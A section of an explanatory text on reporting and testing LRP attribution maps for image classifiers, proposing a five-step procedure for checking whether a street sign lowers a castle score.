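### From reporting advice to a procedure

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a study should publish these along with its map. They name five choices that a study may have to make, depending on the method: what counts as an absent feature, which reference the input is compared with, which path the method follows between the two, how it perturbs the input, and which conservation rule it uses. For LRP, the conservation rule is the central choice. Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for reporting.

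Saying that a map was made with LRP does not specify the rule. The table of properties in Sarpong and Commey's survey has a single row for LRP, which lists it as conserving the score and changing continuously with the input. But the epsilon rule does not conserve the score, and LRP-0 maps jump when a ReLU switches on. The survey's table of randomisation tests lists LRP-ε as passing, but that result does not carry over to z-plus. Readers can apply such results to a published map only if they know which rule was used in each layer.

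Suppose a researcher wants to claim that the street sign lowered the castle score. The following procedure would test the claim:

1. Choose the rule before making any maps of the photographs in the study, using other photographs or a planted shortcut. Write down what would support the claim, such as a negative total inside the sign's outline.
2. Report the rule and its constants for every layer, and whether epsilon is absolute or relative. Include the treatment of biases, pooling, batch normalisation and pixels, the explained output and its value, and anything done to the map afterwards, such as clipping, blurring or scaling.
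3. Repeat the analysis with a second rule that treats negative contributions differently but can still show them. Montavon's composite and LRP-0 above z-plus would be a suitable pair. Uniform z-plus would not. Publish both results, including any disagreement.
4. Explain a second class for the same photograph. In a map for "street sign", the sign should turn from blue to red. Across the whole set of photographs, report how similar the maps for the two classes are, so that readers can see whether the rule responds to the class at all.
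5. Edit the photograph. Replace the sign with a plausible background and check whether the castle logit rises. Cover an equally large area elsewhere for comparison, and repeat with another kind of filling. Then paste the sign into other castle photographs, where the logit should fall.

The last step should involve both removing and adding the feature, as in the watermark study. Covering one of two similar street signs may change nothing, as with the castle's two towers, but adding a sign to a photograph without any would show its effect.
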